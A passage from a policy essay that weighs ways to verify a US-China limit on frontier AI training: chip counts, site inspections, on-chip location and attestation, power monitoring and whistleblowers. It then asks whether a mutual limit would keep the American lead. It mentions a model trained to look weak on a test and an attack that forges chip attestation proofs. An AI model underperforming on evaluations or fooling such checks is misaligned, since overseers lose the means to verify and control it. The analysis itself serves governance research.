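| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips or forbidden training at a known site | Possibly code, training methods and customers' data | Visits feasible now; confidential checks of the work are unproven |
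| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location, and perhaps its use | Little if they work as designed | Location software exists; tamper-proof versions do not |
| Power monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Very little from outside the site | In use for large sites |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Whatever the insider reveals | Some legal protection in the United States; very risky in China |

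#### Chip counts

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Manufacturers' sales records and customs data could show who had bought that many.

Smuggling makes the count unreliable. Smugglers may have brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and a fifth of those would nearly be enough for such a run if they were all H100s in one place. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, because American records don't cover Huawei's output. Smaller runs can also produce strong models, as DeepSeek showed in 2024 when it trained V3 on 2,048 chips.

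#### Data-centre inspection

Inspectors can count the chips at a known site and compare the total with a declaration. End-use visits in earlier decades are a partial precedent, but they showed only that a machine was in place. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would also have to know what the machines were doing.

One method is to record fingerprints during a training run and later rerun a small sample of the work to check whether the results match. Another is to measure traffic between groups of chips, because chips that train a model together must exchange much more data than chips that answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning blurs that difference, since models spend much of this stage producing answers. Inspectors would therefore have the most trouble checking reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears a perplexity limit would encourage.

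An inspector could learn things that would help a competitor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how sensitive this information is even when the inspector is a friendly American organisation. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was targeting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Chinese inspectors would have to rely on a device that reported only whether the site had kept the rules, and both governments would have to trust that device.

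#### On-chip mechanisms

Inspectors can work out roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away, since the signal has to make a round trip. A chip that answered a server in Singapore that quickly could not be in Shenzhen. By December 2025, Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates where its chips are. The method can't locate chips that never reply, but after a long silence inspectors would at least know which ones to look for.

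More ambitious designs would have the chip prove what program it was running, or would stop the chip from joining a large training run without permission. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from secure server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker with those keys could forge the proofs that Nvidia's secure computing mode relies on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a government cheating in its own data centre would have.

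The two governments' distrust of each other's chips is another obstacle. Beijing complained about the H20's security after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips, and American officials would have the same doubts about a monitor that Huawei designed. For these reasons, on-chip proof seems years away from being good enough for a treaty, although location checks could help with export controls much sooner.

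#### Power monitoring

The 29,000 chips in the example would need about 40 megawatts, including cooling. Satellites can photograph the large transformers and cooling equipment at a site of that size. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of big American data centres. But a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 4 megawatts for the same period, roughly as much as a large hospital uses, and a government could hide that inside an ordinary industrial site.

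Sensors inside a data centre can reveal more, because thousands of chips training together speed up and pause at the same moments, causing swings in power use. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how these swings can damage equipment on the electricity grid and proposes ways to smooth them. A company could therefore have good engineering reasons to remove the signal an inspector was looking for.

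#### Whistleblowers

People can report what instruments miss, such as a hidden project or a model trained to look weak on a test. Relying on them also takes little extra effort, since a laboratory cannot run a large project without telling many employees. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and embedded evaluators would give them someone independent to talk to.

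Whistleblowers would have much less protection in China than in the United States. An American researcher can resign and criticise an employer in the press, as Jacob Coxon did in September. A Chinese researcher who told foreigners about a state project could face prosecution for revealing state secrets. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore expose American violations more often than Chinese ones. The Soviet weapons programme shows how long a closed country can keep such a secret. The two governments could reduce the imbalance by letting inspectors interview staff in private, though Beijing would be unlikely to agree.

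For now, verification methods work best on very large projects at known sites. They could probably support a modest agreement, such as a rule that companies declare their largest data centres. They are not yet good enough to give either government confidence that the other is respecting a limit on perplexity or self-improvement.

### Whether a mutual limit would leave the lead intact

Supporters of mutual limits can argue that a rule that slows both countries equally cannot make either fall behind. The example of the speed limit shows that this is true only if both countries obey, the rule slows them by the same proportion, and nobody outside the agreement is close behind. The argument does not hold for a ceiling, even if everyone obeys it.

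Secret projects are the most obvious danger. A hidden laboratory would have fewer chips and fewer customers to learn from, so it might advance more slowly than an open one. But in the example, any pace above six points a year would reduce the lead, even if it were slower than the old pace. The American side would also be tempted to run secret projects, since it has more spare chips and could use them faster.

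Better algorithms weaken any limit based on compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 29,000 chips at the start of an agreement would need about 3,600 two years later, and the site would draw about 5 megawatts instead of 40. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Such a rule would cover many universities and start-ups, so it would burden American innovation far more than a limit on five laboratories would.

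A limit on perplexity has a related weakness. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, creating an "overhang" of unused progress. A company that left the agreement could then advance very quickly, as could a competitor if someone stole or leaked the methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, but outsiders would find it much harder to check ideas than chips. They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, in which case a perplexity limit could fail even if every company complied.

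Open-weight models would create a commercial problem even if everyone complied. The best open models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones. If American laboratories stopped at a ceiling, free Chinese models could reach it within months, and customers would have less reason to pay for American ones. A speed limit would do less damage because American companies would still have better models to sell. Under either kind of limit, no one could recall a published model, and people in third countries could continue to improve it unless their governments joined.

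A limit that applied equally to both countries would still delay AI's benefits. If both waited a year for a model that could speed up drug research, neither would gain on the other, but patients in both would get the drugs later. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years, accepts the delay because he thinks the danger is greater. Someone who considers a catastrophe very unlikely could agree with everything he says about competition with China and still reject the limit because of what Americans would lose.
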